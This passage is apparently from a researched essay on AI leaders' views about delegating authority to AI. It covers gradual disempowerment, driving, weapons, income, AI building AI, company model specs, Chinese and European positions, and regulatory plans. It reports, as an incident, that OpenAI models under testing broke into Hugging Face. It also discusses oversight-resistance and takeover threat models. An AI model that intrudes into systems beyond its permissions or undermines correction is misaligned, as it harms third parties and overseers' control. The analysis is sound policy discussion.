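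Lovely also cites Amodei's comments on how democracies might be involved. In February 2026 Amodei suggested that representative governments could contribute to the document that sets out Claude's values, but said he wouldn't do it now because legislatures are too slow. In September he told CBS that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by several democratic governments, which would take years to set up. By his own forecast, powerful AI might arrive before then. His commitment to democratic control is probably sincere, but it is mostly a plan for later, and Anthropic makes the decisions in the meantime.

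Lovely's objection also has a weakness. No electorate voted on whether to develop electricity or the internet, and few people think that makes either technology illegitimate. The comparison isn't decisive, because the inventors of electricity didn't say it might kill everyone. But it suggests that people need a say over a technology roughly in proportion to how much it could harm them.

### When the AI is wrong

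Even a very good AI makes mistakes, and many copies of one AI can make the same mistake at the same time. Letting AI drive could still save lives. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. Suppose self-driving cars cut that to 8,000, but once every ten years a faulty update kills 100,000 people before anyone can stop it. Deaths would average 18,000 a year, less than half the present number.

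The benefits of self-driving cars outweigh the harm from such a disaster because people can end it. Regulators can take the cars off the road, engineers can repair the fault, and most people still know how to drive. If an AI with permanent authority over a country turned out to have the wrong goals, the harm would continue for as long as the AI existed. It would also be harder to notice than a car crash, since an AI that slowly made people more docile might look successful by every measure it reported.

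Alexander's "God" scenario assumes that people can first become sure the AI is benevolent, and Teslo doubts that they ever could. People wouldn't need complete certainty to start a trial that they could end, but even a small doubt is a strong reason to delay a permanent transfer. If ten more years of research would reduce the chance of a terrible mistake from 5% to 1%, waiting would mean giving up ten years of better government to avoid an extra 4-percentage-point risk of losing everything for good. Most of the lives that AI might save depend on better medicine, which it could provide without governing anyone, so people who expect it to save millions of lives a year have less reason to object to the delay.

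### Losing control without deciding to

People might also lose authority without ever handing it over. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four co-authors, is the best-known account of how this could happen. It argues that economies, governments and culture have served people reasonably well partly because they depended on people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI replaces people in these roles, there is less pressure on these systems to respond to what people want.

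This process can happen even if no AI seeks power. Suppose one insurance company lets AI run most of its business and can then charge less than its competitors, who have to do the same or close. The government comes to depend on taxes from AI companies and listens to them more than to the clerks who lost their jobs. AI also produces most of the news and entertainment, so voters learn about these changes largely from the systems that benefit from them. Each step is a reasonable choice for whoever makes it, and anyone who refuses falls behind. Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues think the result could be permanent, and could even lead to human extinction if the economy stopped providing for people's needs.

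Altman described a similar danger before the dispute over handover began. At a Federal Reserve event in July 2025, he said that AI could become so embedded in society that people have to rely on it without understanding it, and that society could "veer off in a sort of strange direction" without anyone meaning harm. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his example of a president who can't do better than follow ChatGPT's recommendations. Following each one might be the right decision, but after a few years the president would do little more than pass them on.

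The Washington Times column claims this may already be happening, because Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he often asked AI for a second opinion. This is a poor example, since someone who asks for a second opinion already has their own and can ignore the advice. A better test is whether officials would still know what to do if the AI were unavailable for a month. The column's complaint about Altman is more convincing, because soon after his warning OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 for a year, which would encourage the reliance he had described.

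Dean Ball of OpenAI works mainly on this subject. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), he shares Amodei's worry that rulers could stop needing people's cooperation, and adds that people could then lose their power while elections continue as usual. He wants human institutions to keep "primacy in the direction of world affairs", even if they have to change a great deal. He would also protect individuals' autonomy in using AI, even if that sometimes means less security and growth, and he wants any high-stakes action by an AI to be traceable to a responsible person or organization.

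Ball introduced the phrase "silent consensus", now popular in this debate, in a lecture at Harvard in October 2026. OpenAI later published the lecture as *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), with a note that the views were his own. He uses the phrase for the AI industry's belief that machines will replace people as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him explaining that people share this belief because they think the change is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good.

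Ball doesn't think this is inevitable. Someone who believed it was five or ten years ago, he says, would have expected models as capable as today's to cause far more unemployment than they have. This is a fair point against confident forecasts, but the evidence is weak. According to Anthropic's economist, AI hasn't raised unemployment partly because people still have to direct complex work and catch mistakes. If models stop needing that help, the past few years will be a poor guide to what comes next. Ball admits he could be wrong. If companies run entirely by AI start beating companies run by people, he says, many basic principles of liberalism might have to "go out the window".

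Ball's solution is for people to use AI to expand their own abilities, which assumes they are free to choose how they use it. Kulveit, Douglas and their colleagues think competition would take that choice away. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, making nearly the same point. Roon says it is easy to oppose handing things over in principle, but betting on AI has been the best predictor of success for decades, so organizations keep handing more over to it. A single company can't solve this problem by insisting on human managers, though laws that apply to all its competitors might. Countries would then face the same competitive pressure from each other.

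Mowshowitz concludes that the companies' only real alternative to handing control to AI is not building superintelligence. He discusses another alternative proposed by the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak, which is to use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others and stop dangerous ones from overtaking them. By Mowshowitz's account, Barak accepts that this would require limiting the speed of progress and doesn't know how to do that. Mowshowitz may be too quick to dismiss partial measures, such as keeping enough trained staff to run essential services without AI. But he is right that Altman and Wang don't explain how people would stay in control when they say that people should.

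### Pet Labradors and limited machines

Musk doesn't expect people to stay in control. He has said for more than a decade that superintelligence would leave humans "like pet Labradors". People in that position could be healthy and even happy but have no say in anything important, just as a well-kept Labrador doesn't choose where the family lives or whether to have puppies.

This is more a forecast than a recommendation, and Musk has also supported connecting human brains to computers so that people can keep up with AI. But he doesn't always sound worried. Teslo quotes him saying that superintelligence spreading through space would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Musk reposted Amodei's denial with only the comment "Interesting".

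Suleyman proposes the opposite in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, an essay Microsoft published in November 2025. He wants AI that is far better than people at particular things but always works for them and stays within limits. He doesn't want a general system with a high degree of independence. His examples are a personal AI companion, clean energy and "medical superintelligence", which would diagnose illnesses better than any doctor.

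Limiting superintelligence to particular fields would avoid some of the hardest problems, since an AI that can only diagnose illnesses can't take over the city budget. This limit would also keep much of what people want most from AI, which is a good answer to the claim that curing cancer requires giving up control. It would do little to stop people from gradually becoming dependent on AI, because doctors could still forget how to diagnose patients. The plan would also be hard to keep to if competitors sold general systems that could do medicine and everything else, and a superhuman personal companion already sounds like a fairly general system.

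### Five hard cases

No leader has fully addressed all five cases in this table, so some entries rely on what the leader's company does.

| | Driving | Drug design | Autonomous weapons | Allocating income | AI building AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei | Mostly in favor | Mostly in favor | Only if adversaries have them, and not with today's models | Considered it in 2024; now wants elected governments to decide | Not without real human supervision |
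| Altman | Little said | In favor, if people keep control | People stay responsible for the use of force | Wants everyone to own a share | Expects it, and has backed calls for caution |
| Hassabis | Sister company runs robotaxis | In favor; founded a company to do it | Pledged in 2018 not to help; Google has since relaxed its rules | Little said | Has backed calls for caution |
| Musk | Strongly in favor | Little said | Signed the same pledge | Federal checks | Has backed calls for caution |
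| Zuckerberg | Little said | In favor; funds research | Little said | Opposes a centrally run "dole" | In favor, if most computing power serves people |
| Suleyman | Little said | In favor, within limits | Signed the same pledge | Little said | Wants tight limits on independence |

Nobody in the table opposes letting AI design drugs. The AI proposes a molecule, and people then test it and decide whether to approve it. Doctors have used many drugs for years before anyone could explain how they worked, so it would not be new if researchers didn't understand why an AI-designed drug worked.

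Letting AI drive is also fairly uncontroversial today, but it could lead to pressure on people to stop driving. In 2015 Musk said that people might one day outlaw human driving because it was too dangerous. He then explained that he hoped they wouldn't, and that Tesla would always support people's right to drive. The second step of the argument for delegation implies that a ban would be right as soon as self-driving cars were safe enough. Someone who agrees with Musk that people should still be allowed to drive has accepted that freedom is sometimes worth a few extra deaths.

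The leaders' positions have changed most on weapons. In 2018, Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman and Musk all signed a pledge not to take part in developing lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025, Google dropped its own promise not to build AI for weapons, and Hassabis was one of two executives who signed the announcement. A year later, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable. At about the same time, Altman announced that OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon kept people responsible for the use of force.

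Amodei's position on weapons is the easiest to criticize. If "adversaries have them" is a good enough reason to have such weapons, then each side's weapons justify the other's, and people could lose control of war without any government wanting that to happen. He would presumably reply that a democracy that fought at human speed might lose. Both claims can be true, which is a reason for governments to agree on limits before either side deploys such weapons.

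The leaders come closest to agreeing that AI shouldn't decide in the case of income, although Amodei's 2024 essay leaves some doubt. Their proposals differ in who controls the money, but Altman's fund and Musk's checks both depend on rules that people make. A government could still use AI to process claims. It would be automating a task rather than handing over the decision, provided that claimants could appeal to a person with the power to change the outcome. If officials approved whatever the AI recommended, the AI would in practice be deciding who received the money.

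AI building AI is the most important of the five, because it could affect all the others. If people don't understand how a new model was built, they can't be confident about letting it drive, fight or hand out money. Amodei acknowledged on November 25 that people "may want limits" on the process, and that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself. He didn't say where the limit should be. Anthropic has told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. In June it had put the figure at more than 80%. The share of code is a rough measure of AI's role, since the people who choose what to build may write very little of it, but as the share rises, fewer steps require a person. Wang doubts that humans could control unconstrained self-improvement at all.

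### What the companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a long document about how their models should behave. Both companies use these documents in training, so the documents are better evidence of how the companies think about human control than interviews are.

In the October 2025 edition of its *Model Spec*, OpenAI says it aims for models that are useful, safe and aligned with the needs of users and developers. The models follow a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules take priority over developers' instructions, and developers' instructions over users'. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously", because if it trained models to obey only the instructions that were good for society, OpenAI would be deciding what is good for society.

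OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It treats faithfulness as the foundation. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI said that models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries and under human oversight. Instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people value, but the company now wants models to use more judgment in situations that instructions don't cover.

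In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to use judgment and have good values of its own, and explains the reasons for most of its rules. But it puts "broad safety" ahead of ethics when the two conflict. Broad safety means that Claude shouldn't undermine people's ability to oversee and correct AI. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but it shouldn't lie to its overseers, sabotage their work or resist shutdown or retraining. Anthropic gives safety this priority because training is imperfect, so a model could have bad values without knowing it.

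A model that mainly follows instructions is only as good as the people at the top of the chain of command, while one that relies on its own values is only as good as those values. OpenAI guards against the first weakness with boundaries that no user can remove. Anthropic guards against the second with a short list of things Claude must never do, including helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power over society.

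In the constitution, which also bears on the dispute of November 2026, Anthropic justifies prioritizing oversight by the current stage of AI development and expects to give Claude more independence as trust grows. A critic could reasonably see this as a path towards handover. But Anthropic also warns there that people might give AI irrevocable power unwisely or by accident, and says it wants to avoid such decisions now wherever possible. Amodei took a similar position in his denial, and since the constitution predates the dispute, he can't have invented that position in November to calm investors.

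If the mayor of the ambulance city asked each model to run the budget permanently and hide this from the council, both companies' rules would give the model good reasons to refuse, since it would be deceiving the people who are supposed to oversee it. If the council voted openly to let an AI set the budget for a year, both models could probably accept. The difficult case is a council that renews the arrangement every year until nobody remembers how to draw up a budget. It is difficult because the rules cover how a model should behave, and the model would have behaved well.

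Written rules do not guarantee that a model will follow them, either. OpenAI already had its Model Spec when the models it was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. For now, a company that wants people to stay in control also needs ways to notice when a model ignores its instructions, and staff who can stop it.

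## What leaders in China and Europe say

Almost everyone discussed so far works for an American company. Chinese developers also expect AGI, and some expect AI to take most jobs, but they have said very little about how people without work would get an income or who would control the machines. In Europe, two prominent figures doubt the forecast of AGI. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, doesn't think AGI is a useful goal. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks today's methods won't lead to it.

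### A warning at Wuzhen

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company, became famous in early 2025 for its cheap open-weight models, then avoided public events for most of the year. In November it sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to a government-organized internet conference in Wuzhen. He said there that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, according to RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025). In Geopolitechs' *Full Transcript*, an English version of the discussion in which he is named Victor Chen, he gave technology companies a different duty in each of three periods.

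| Period, counted from 2025 | What Chen expects | What companies should do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The next 3–5 years | A "honeymoon" in which AI can't do many jobs alone but makes people more productive | Spread the technology cheaply |
| 5–10 years | AI starts to replace some jobs | Warn people which jobs and skills will go first |
| 10–20 years | AI may replace most jobs and shake the social order | Protect people's safety and help to rebuild that order |

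Much like Amodei, Chen argues that industrial machines were tools and people remained the only intelligent workers, whereas AI could become smarter than people. But Chen expects this to take longer. Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs runs until May 2030, when the honeymoon period Chen describes would just be ending.

Chen also doubts that anyone can slow AI down. He argues that a company can make exceptional profits from AI only by capturing the value of the labor it replaces, so some company will always push ahead. This argument overlooks profits from things no number of workers could have produced, such as a new drug. He didn't say how people would live once AI had replaced them. His most concrete proposal is the duty to warn, and Anthropic's published measure of which occupations are most exposed to AI is an early version of such a warning.

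Shengyu Liu, an engineer who wrote a core component of DeepSeek's V4.1 model, expects AI to match or beat him at such work within six months to a year, Yicai Global reported in September 2026 (*Key DeepSeek Engineer Sees AI Surpassing His Coding Skills Within a Year*). He noted that the better his code is, the faster the next model improves and the sooner it replaces him. He doesn't expect to be unemployed, but he may have to give up the work he loves and direct AI agents instead. If one person directing agents can do the work of several engineers, some of his colleagues could lose their jobs even if he keeps his.

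### What Liang Wenfeng told investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, rarely speaks in public. The fullest record of his views is a transcript of a May 2026 meeting with investors, which leaked in July. Feng's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (2026) reports that DeepSeek didn't confirm the transcript was authentic. But an institution that invested in the company vouched for it to 李 and 温 (2026), in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么*. Speech-recognition software produced the text, and Huxiu's *来自微信群的“梁文锋谈话实录”* (2026), which published it, warns that names, numbers and wording may be wrong. So the transcript is better evidence of his general views than of his exact words.

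Liang describes AI progress as a staircase. Models learned to reason step by step in 2025 and to work as agents in 2026, and next they must learn to keep learning after their training ends. After that he expects a singularity, when a model can do almost everything people can and develops its own successor. Robots that do housework and look after old people come last. He doesn't expect AGI to arrive at a single moment, but says progress may become "non-linear" because AI speeds up AI research, according to The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*. DeepSeek's first goal for its next model is for it to help the company build the one after it.

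This technical forecast is much the same as the American leaders', but Liang differs from them on profits. He suggested that AI might eventually account for, say, 10% of GDP, which would be about $12 trillion a year in today's world economy. He thinks any company that tried to keep all of that would be left behind, so he recommends "restraint", meaning open models and modest prices. He also thinks competition will prevent AI companies from taking most of the profit, since they differ mainly in their costs and in how soon they reach each new capability.

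DeepSeek sets its prices so that new equipment pays for itself in ten months. A machine that kept earning at that rate for five years would bring in six times what it cost, which matches Liang's description of a sixfold profit. The real return is lower because this calculation leaves out research and salaries, and because older machines earn less. The return is still good for a company that is limiting its prices, but DeepSeek does seem to be giving up money, since Liang said that doubling the price would hardly reduce demand.

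Even if competition keeps AI prices low, workers won't necessarily benefit. If a law firm replaces its paralegals with a cheap DeepSeek model, the savings go to the firm or its clients. Cheaper models also give firms more reason to replace workers.

Liang's singularity could also undermine the competition he relies on, because a lab with self-improving models could pull far ahead of the others, as Zuckerberg warns. Liang doesn't say why the market would stay competitive after that.

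The dangers of AGI never came up in the four-hour conversation, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. The meeting was about an investment, so the omission doesn't show that Liang is unconcerned about them.

### Alibaba's road to superintelligence

Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, gave a speech on superintelligence in September 2025. Wu considers AGI inevitable and says its goal is to free people from 80% of routine work. The commentator afraw, who attended, wrote in *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou* (2025) that the speech was the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously promoted the idea of superintelligence. The full text is in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*.

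Wu describes three stages of AI development. AI first learned from what people have written, and now it uses tools to pursue goals that people set. In the third stage it improves itself, which Wu thinks requires data straight from the physical world. For instance, a carmaker planning a new model relies on surveys of what drivers say they want. Wu thinks an AI with access to all the raw data from the cars could design a better car.

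Wu is optimistic about people's place in this future because earlier technologies created new kinds of demand. He imagines each person having the equivalent of 100 GPUs, the chips that run AI, working for them day and night. A common AI chip uses about 700 watts, so running 100 for each of China's 1.4 billion people would take more than 25 times the electricity the world generates. Future chips will be more efficient, but for a long time only people who could pay for computing power on that scale would get it. Wu doesn't say how everyone else would get their share, or what people would live on if AI did their routine work.

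Wu wants Alibaba's open models to become the "Android" of AI, free for anyone to build on. But he also expects that only five or six cloud platforms in the world will be able to meet the demand for computing, and he wants Alibaba to run one of them. Developers could then own their software and still depend on a handful of companies to run it. Wu says people set the goals in the second stage, but he doesn't say who would set them in the third.

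### Beijing's plans and a thin record

China's government has emphasized using AI more than reaching AGI. Its "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Digital Watch's *China's AI+ Economy*. Panelists in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy* compared AI to water and electricity, and largely agreed that the challenge was how it changes people's skills, not whether it replaces them. The head of a Chinese software association said something similar about programmers at a ministry press conference in September 2026. Wu also used this kind of language in his speech when he called tokens "the electricity of the future", but a company that sells cloud computing might have chosen the same comparison without government encouragement.

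The plan also directs officials to assess the risks to employment and favor uses of AI that create jobs. An executive who predicts mass unemployment is therefore casting doubt on a policy of rapid adoption. Thorbecke (2025) writes in *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that Beijing has spent years trying to suppress discussion of AI's social dangers. Yet Chen gave his warning at the government's own conference, so the subject isn't completely off limits. Outsiders can't tell which Chinese executives avoid the subject out of caution and which are more interested in other things.

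Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, gives advice about jobs in a talk published by PKU BiMBA, a business program at Peking University. He contrasts working on an assembly line, where conditions are predictable, with repairing air conditioners, where every building is different. He thinks the safest jobs depend on human relationships, such as nursing and teaching, because people will entrust their safety or their children only to another person. That claim is too strong, since people already trust driverless taxis with their safety.

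Other Chinese developers have said less about these questions. Zhipu's chief executive thinks AGI is a matter of time if people define it concretely, for instance as average human performance across a wide range of abilities, according to Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*. This is close to Legg's minimal AGI. Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* reports that at a summit in early 2026, Zhipu's Tang Jie cautioned against enthusiasm about Chinese open models, but he was commenting on the industry's progress. The heads of Moonshot and MiniMax have said little on record about income, power or human control after AGI, which isn't evidence that they agree or disagree with the American leaders.

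### Mensch on AGI and dependence

Mensch has long objected to the way American leaders talk about AGI. In April 2024 he called their fascination with it "very religious" and said that, as a strong atheist, he didn't believe in AGI (Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*). By January 2026, according to the consultancy Global Advisors, he was willing to call AGI a "north star", a direction for continually improving systems. He argues that a company is too complex for one abstract idea like AGI to solve its problems.

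Mensch's comparison with religion is about how people talk about AGI, so no test of a model could support or refute it. His point about companies can be tested, and the evidence from 2026 is mixed. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra got much better at very different kinds of work, which is evidence against the idea that generality is only an aspiration. But most businesses changed slowly even with access to such models, as he would expect. This is a good reason to doubt that the economy will change quickly, though it could still change a great deal over time.

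In CNBC's *Can Europe Build an AI Champion?* (2026), Mensch estimated that spending on AI could reach 10% of wages within about five years. Wages worldwide total roughly $50 trillion, so that would be $5 trillion, or about 4% of today's world economy. Europe's share would be around $1 trillion. Europe already sends about $250 billion a year to the United States for digital services, and Mensch says American companies reinvest this money in research at home, which increases Europe's dependence. He has warned French lawmakers that Europe has two years to build its own AI infrastructure or risk becoming a "vassal state".

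When Mensch warns of a trillion-dollar deficit, he assumes that Europeans will buy nearly all their AI from abroad and that it will stay expensive. If Liang is right that competition will keep profits down, the bill could be much smaller. Mensch makes a stronger case about who would control the supply. He told a French inquiry that the army shouldn't let Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws, scan its code, because the resulting dependence would be nearly impossible to reverse (The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*). Even if a country insists that people make every important decision, a foreign supplier might be able to switch off the systems they need to carry those decisions out.

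Mistral can only reduce this problem, since it relies on imported chips itself. Mensch doesn't consider this a serious short-term weakness, because the chip industry also depends on Europe, particularly on the Dutch company ASML, whose machines make the most advanced chips.

Mensch says little about supporting people who lose their jobs, though a European supplier would at least pay its taxes in Europe. He has also called deskilling the biggest risk from AI, according to an interview headline cited in *Arthur Mensch*, a copy of his Wikipedia entry. This risk doesn't depend on AGI, because people can forget how to do a job long before a machine can do all of it.

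### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, when he left to start AMI Labs in Paris. The company builds "world models", which learn from video and other sensory data how the physical world behaves. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence eventually, but he argues that language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text, won't reach it however large they become.

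One of his arguments is that text contains too little information. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and, if the eyes send the brain 2 million bytes a second, has taken in about 115 trillion bytes. A large language model might learn from 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 90 trillion bytes, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. So the child has taken in more data than the model, including many things that nobody bothers to write down.

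This is a good argument that text leaves a lot out, but it doesn't show that a machine needs the rest to do office work. People who have been blind from birth take in far less data than sighted people and still become lawyers and mathematicians. Developers now also train models on images, sound and the results of the models' own actions, so the comparison with text alone applies to older systems.

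LeCun has also argued that mistakes accumulate. If each token has a probability e of sending an answer off course, and the model can't recover, the chance that an answer of n tokens is right is:

P = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 5,000 tokens would be right less than 1% of the time. The formula is correct, but models can often recover from mistakes. A coding agent runs its program, sees that it fails and fixes it. If it catches 99 of every 100 mistakes, its chance of success rises to about 95%. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code, which would be impossible if errors accumulated as LeCun's argument assumes. The argument still has some force for tasks where a model can't check its work, such as advising on whether two companies should merge.

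His claim that language models don't understand the physical world has held up better. At Wuzhen, Wang Xingxing of the robot maker Unitree said that robotics lacked good model designs and enough data, partly because every manufacturer's robots are different. Zhu Qiuguo, who also makes robots, thought it might take five to ten years to bring robots into factories and homes in large numbers.

Developers disagree about whether AI has to solve this problem before it can reach human level. LeCun thinks it does. According to ChinaTalk, Liang considers world models "irrelevant" to reaching higher intelligence and expects self-improving AI to work out robotics afterwards. His colleague Chen was closer to LeCun's view at Wuzhen, where he said AI needed more links to the real world. All three think today's models lack something important, and Liang and Chen, like Hassabis, single out the ability to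 keep learning. AI's achievements in 2026 don't settle who is right, because most were in work that people do at a computer.

Even if LeCun is right about the physical world, office workers would still have reason to worry. Amodei's powerful AI has no body, and searching legal documents doesn't require knowledge of how objects fall. LeCun's view that fears of mass unemployment are overstated therefore needs separate support. He argues that new technology spreads only as fast as people learn to use it, and that economies have always created new work. He also advises people to listen to economists on this subject rather than AI scientists like himself.

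National employment figures support LeCun so far, though the weak hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI is less reassuring. Economists' own scenarios range from very small effects to enormous ones, so deferring to them doesn't settle the matter. History would also be a poorer guide if LeCun's research succeeded, because a machine that understood the physical world as well as people do could take the manual jobs that former office workers might otherwise move into. His reassurance about employment is therefore most convincing if AMI Labs takes a long time to reach its goal.

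## How to regulate AI and how fast to build it

LeCun's reassurance about jobs depends on technology spreading no faster than people can adapt to it. If it spreads faster, a government can either slow it down or help people adapt. The leaders mostly discuss a slowdown as a safety measure, but it would also give people more time to adjust to economic change.

Suppose AI eliminates 10 million American jobs, and 1.5 million of the people who held them can find new work each year.

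| Jobs disappear over | Most people out of work at once | Total time people spend out of work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 7 million | 23 million years |
| 5 years | 2.5 million | 8 million years |

When the job losses take five years, people spend about a third as much time unemployed as in the other case, even though the same number of jobs disappears and the last person finds work after nearly seven years in both.

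This benefit depends on workers having new jobs to move into. If AI leaves millions of people without any, a slowdown only postpones their unemployment, though it also gives governments time to set up income support. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei adds that society needs time to work out how people will find purpose, and he thinks policy can help most by "buying us time."

Slower progress at the frontier wouldn't protect many jobs right away. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI did only about a tenth of the work it was suited to in late 2025, so businesses could keep replacing staff with existing models for years. Tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs, one of the measures Amodei lists, would affect decisions to replace staff more directly than a limit on training new models.

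Amodei also wants drug approval to move faster. A new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the American or European approval process, and he worries that regulators will delay AI's benefits but not its dangers. He wants them to prepare now to accept computer simulations in place of some animal tests.

*How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. josefely wrote the post partly for friends who know little about AI safety but support a slowdown because they are concerned about jobs.

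### Aviation, brokers and nuclear power

Before June 2026, Anthropic mainly supported transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety tests and report serious incidents. Amodei thought the dangers were still too vague for stricter rules, and that an early law might force companies to spend their effort on the wrong things. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* called this approach naive for someone who thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. Even California's fairly mild transparency law came almost three years after the release of ChatGPT.

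In June, Amodei decided that the time for binding rules had come. His main evidence was Anthropic's Mythos Preview, whose skill at finding security flaws he considered proof of AI's strategic importance. Within five weeks, the heads of the three leading labs had each published a plan, and each took an existing regulator as his model:

- Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the government agency that certifies aircraft and can ground them.
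- Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American brokers. The industry pays for it and a federal agency supervises it.
- Altman's model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sends inspectors to nuclear sites around the world.

Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* notes that all three men want outsiders to examine the most capable models before public release and want the United States to take the lead.

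A contributor to Lawfare had proposed the FINRA model in April, and Google adopted it in June, but Hassabis drew the most attention to it and had the most ambitious schedule. He told Axios in July that he wanted the new body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Three days after his essay came out, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, treat this as a sign that the government was close to a decision.

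### What would happen to a dangerous model

Suppose an American company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains a model that can break into the systems that run power grids. Its managers think their safeguards will stop customers from misusing it, and a rival is about to release a similar model.

| | Amodei | Hassabis | Altman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who tests it | The company, then an independent evaluator | The standards body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Experts working to the forum's standards |
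| Who can stop it | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | At first only the company, later the standards body | Mostly national governments |
| What happens if it comes from abroad | Democracies coordinate their rules and deny chips to countries outside their coalition | It must eventually pass the same tests to enter the US market | Countries that break the rules lose access to the technology |

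The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published with Amodei's essay is the most detailed. It would cover developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on research. The computing threshold is low. Ten thousand chips, each doing a quadrillion useful operations a second, would reach it in under 12 days. So small companies would be exempt mainly because of the money thresholds, even if they built something dangerous.

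The company in the example is large enough to qualify, so it would have to test its model for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. An independent evaluator would then read the company's unredacted risk report, question its staff and publish a review. If the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on, the agency could seek fines, forbid the company to release more models or restrict the existing one.

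Axios describes this as a federal power to block releases from the first day. Anthropic more tentatively presents the blocking power as a set of options and suggests that lawmakers could start with something lighter. In one option, the agency would have to sue. In another, it could act only on failures in the process or on a finding of danger by the developer or the evaluator, not on its own view of the risk. Under that option, the agency could do nothing if a qualified evaluator had enough time and access but still missed the problem. Anthropic also doesn't clearly require companies to wait for the evaluator's verdict before they release a model, whereas an airline can't carry passengers on a type of aircraft that the FAA hasn't certified. This matters a great deal for open-weight models, because nobody can reverse their release.

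Under Hassabis's plan, a company would at first share its model voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. A company with a rival close behind might decide not to share. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before it could be sold in the United States. Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on regularly updated tests, not by its developer's revenue, so his plan would cover a dangerous model from a small company, which Anthropic's thresholds could miss.

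Altman's plan is the least specific about regulation within the United States. He told a summit in India in February 2026 that the world might need "something like an IAEA" (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)), and he raised the idea with G7 leaders in June. In a July newspaper article he proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyze risks and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026)). OpenAI published a separate framework for the United States in June. Under that framework the evaluator can't block a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), so OpenAI could release a model that can hack power grids even after a critical report. OpenAI has since called for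 mandatory national safety requirements.

If a Chinese company built the same model and published its weights online, Hassabis's test could keep it out of American products but wouldn't stop a criminal from using it to attack the grid. Denying chips to China might delay the next such model but wouldn't affect one that already exists. Altman's forum could withhold American AI, a serious penalty for most countries but a much smaller one for China, which already has Kimi K3. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China wants to build its own alternative institutions for governing AI.

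The nuclear comparison helps with only part of this problem. Inspectors can count chips and visit data centers, much as they count uranium and visit reactors, but a finished model is a file that someone can copy in an afternoon.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* makes the fair objection to Amodei's plan that if AI is as dangerous as he says, rules can't cover only one group of countries. It recommends a United Nations process to work out how countries could verify each other's compliance. Amodei did hope the whole world would eventually join his coalition, and in September he also proposed that democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

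### From testing to pacing

The three plans focus on the release of a finished model, but OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while the company was still testing them. A review 30 days before release would have come too late. If AI systems are building their successors, much of the danger could arise inside companies before outsiders see anything.

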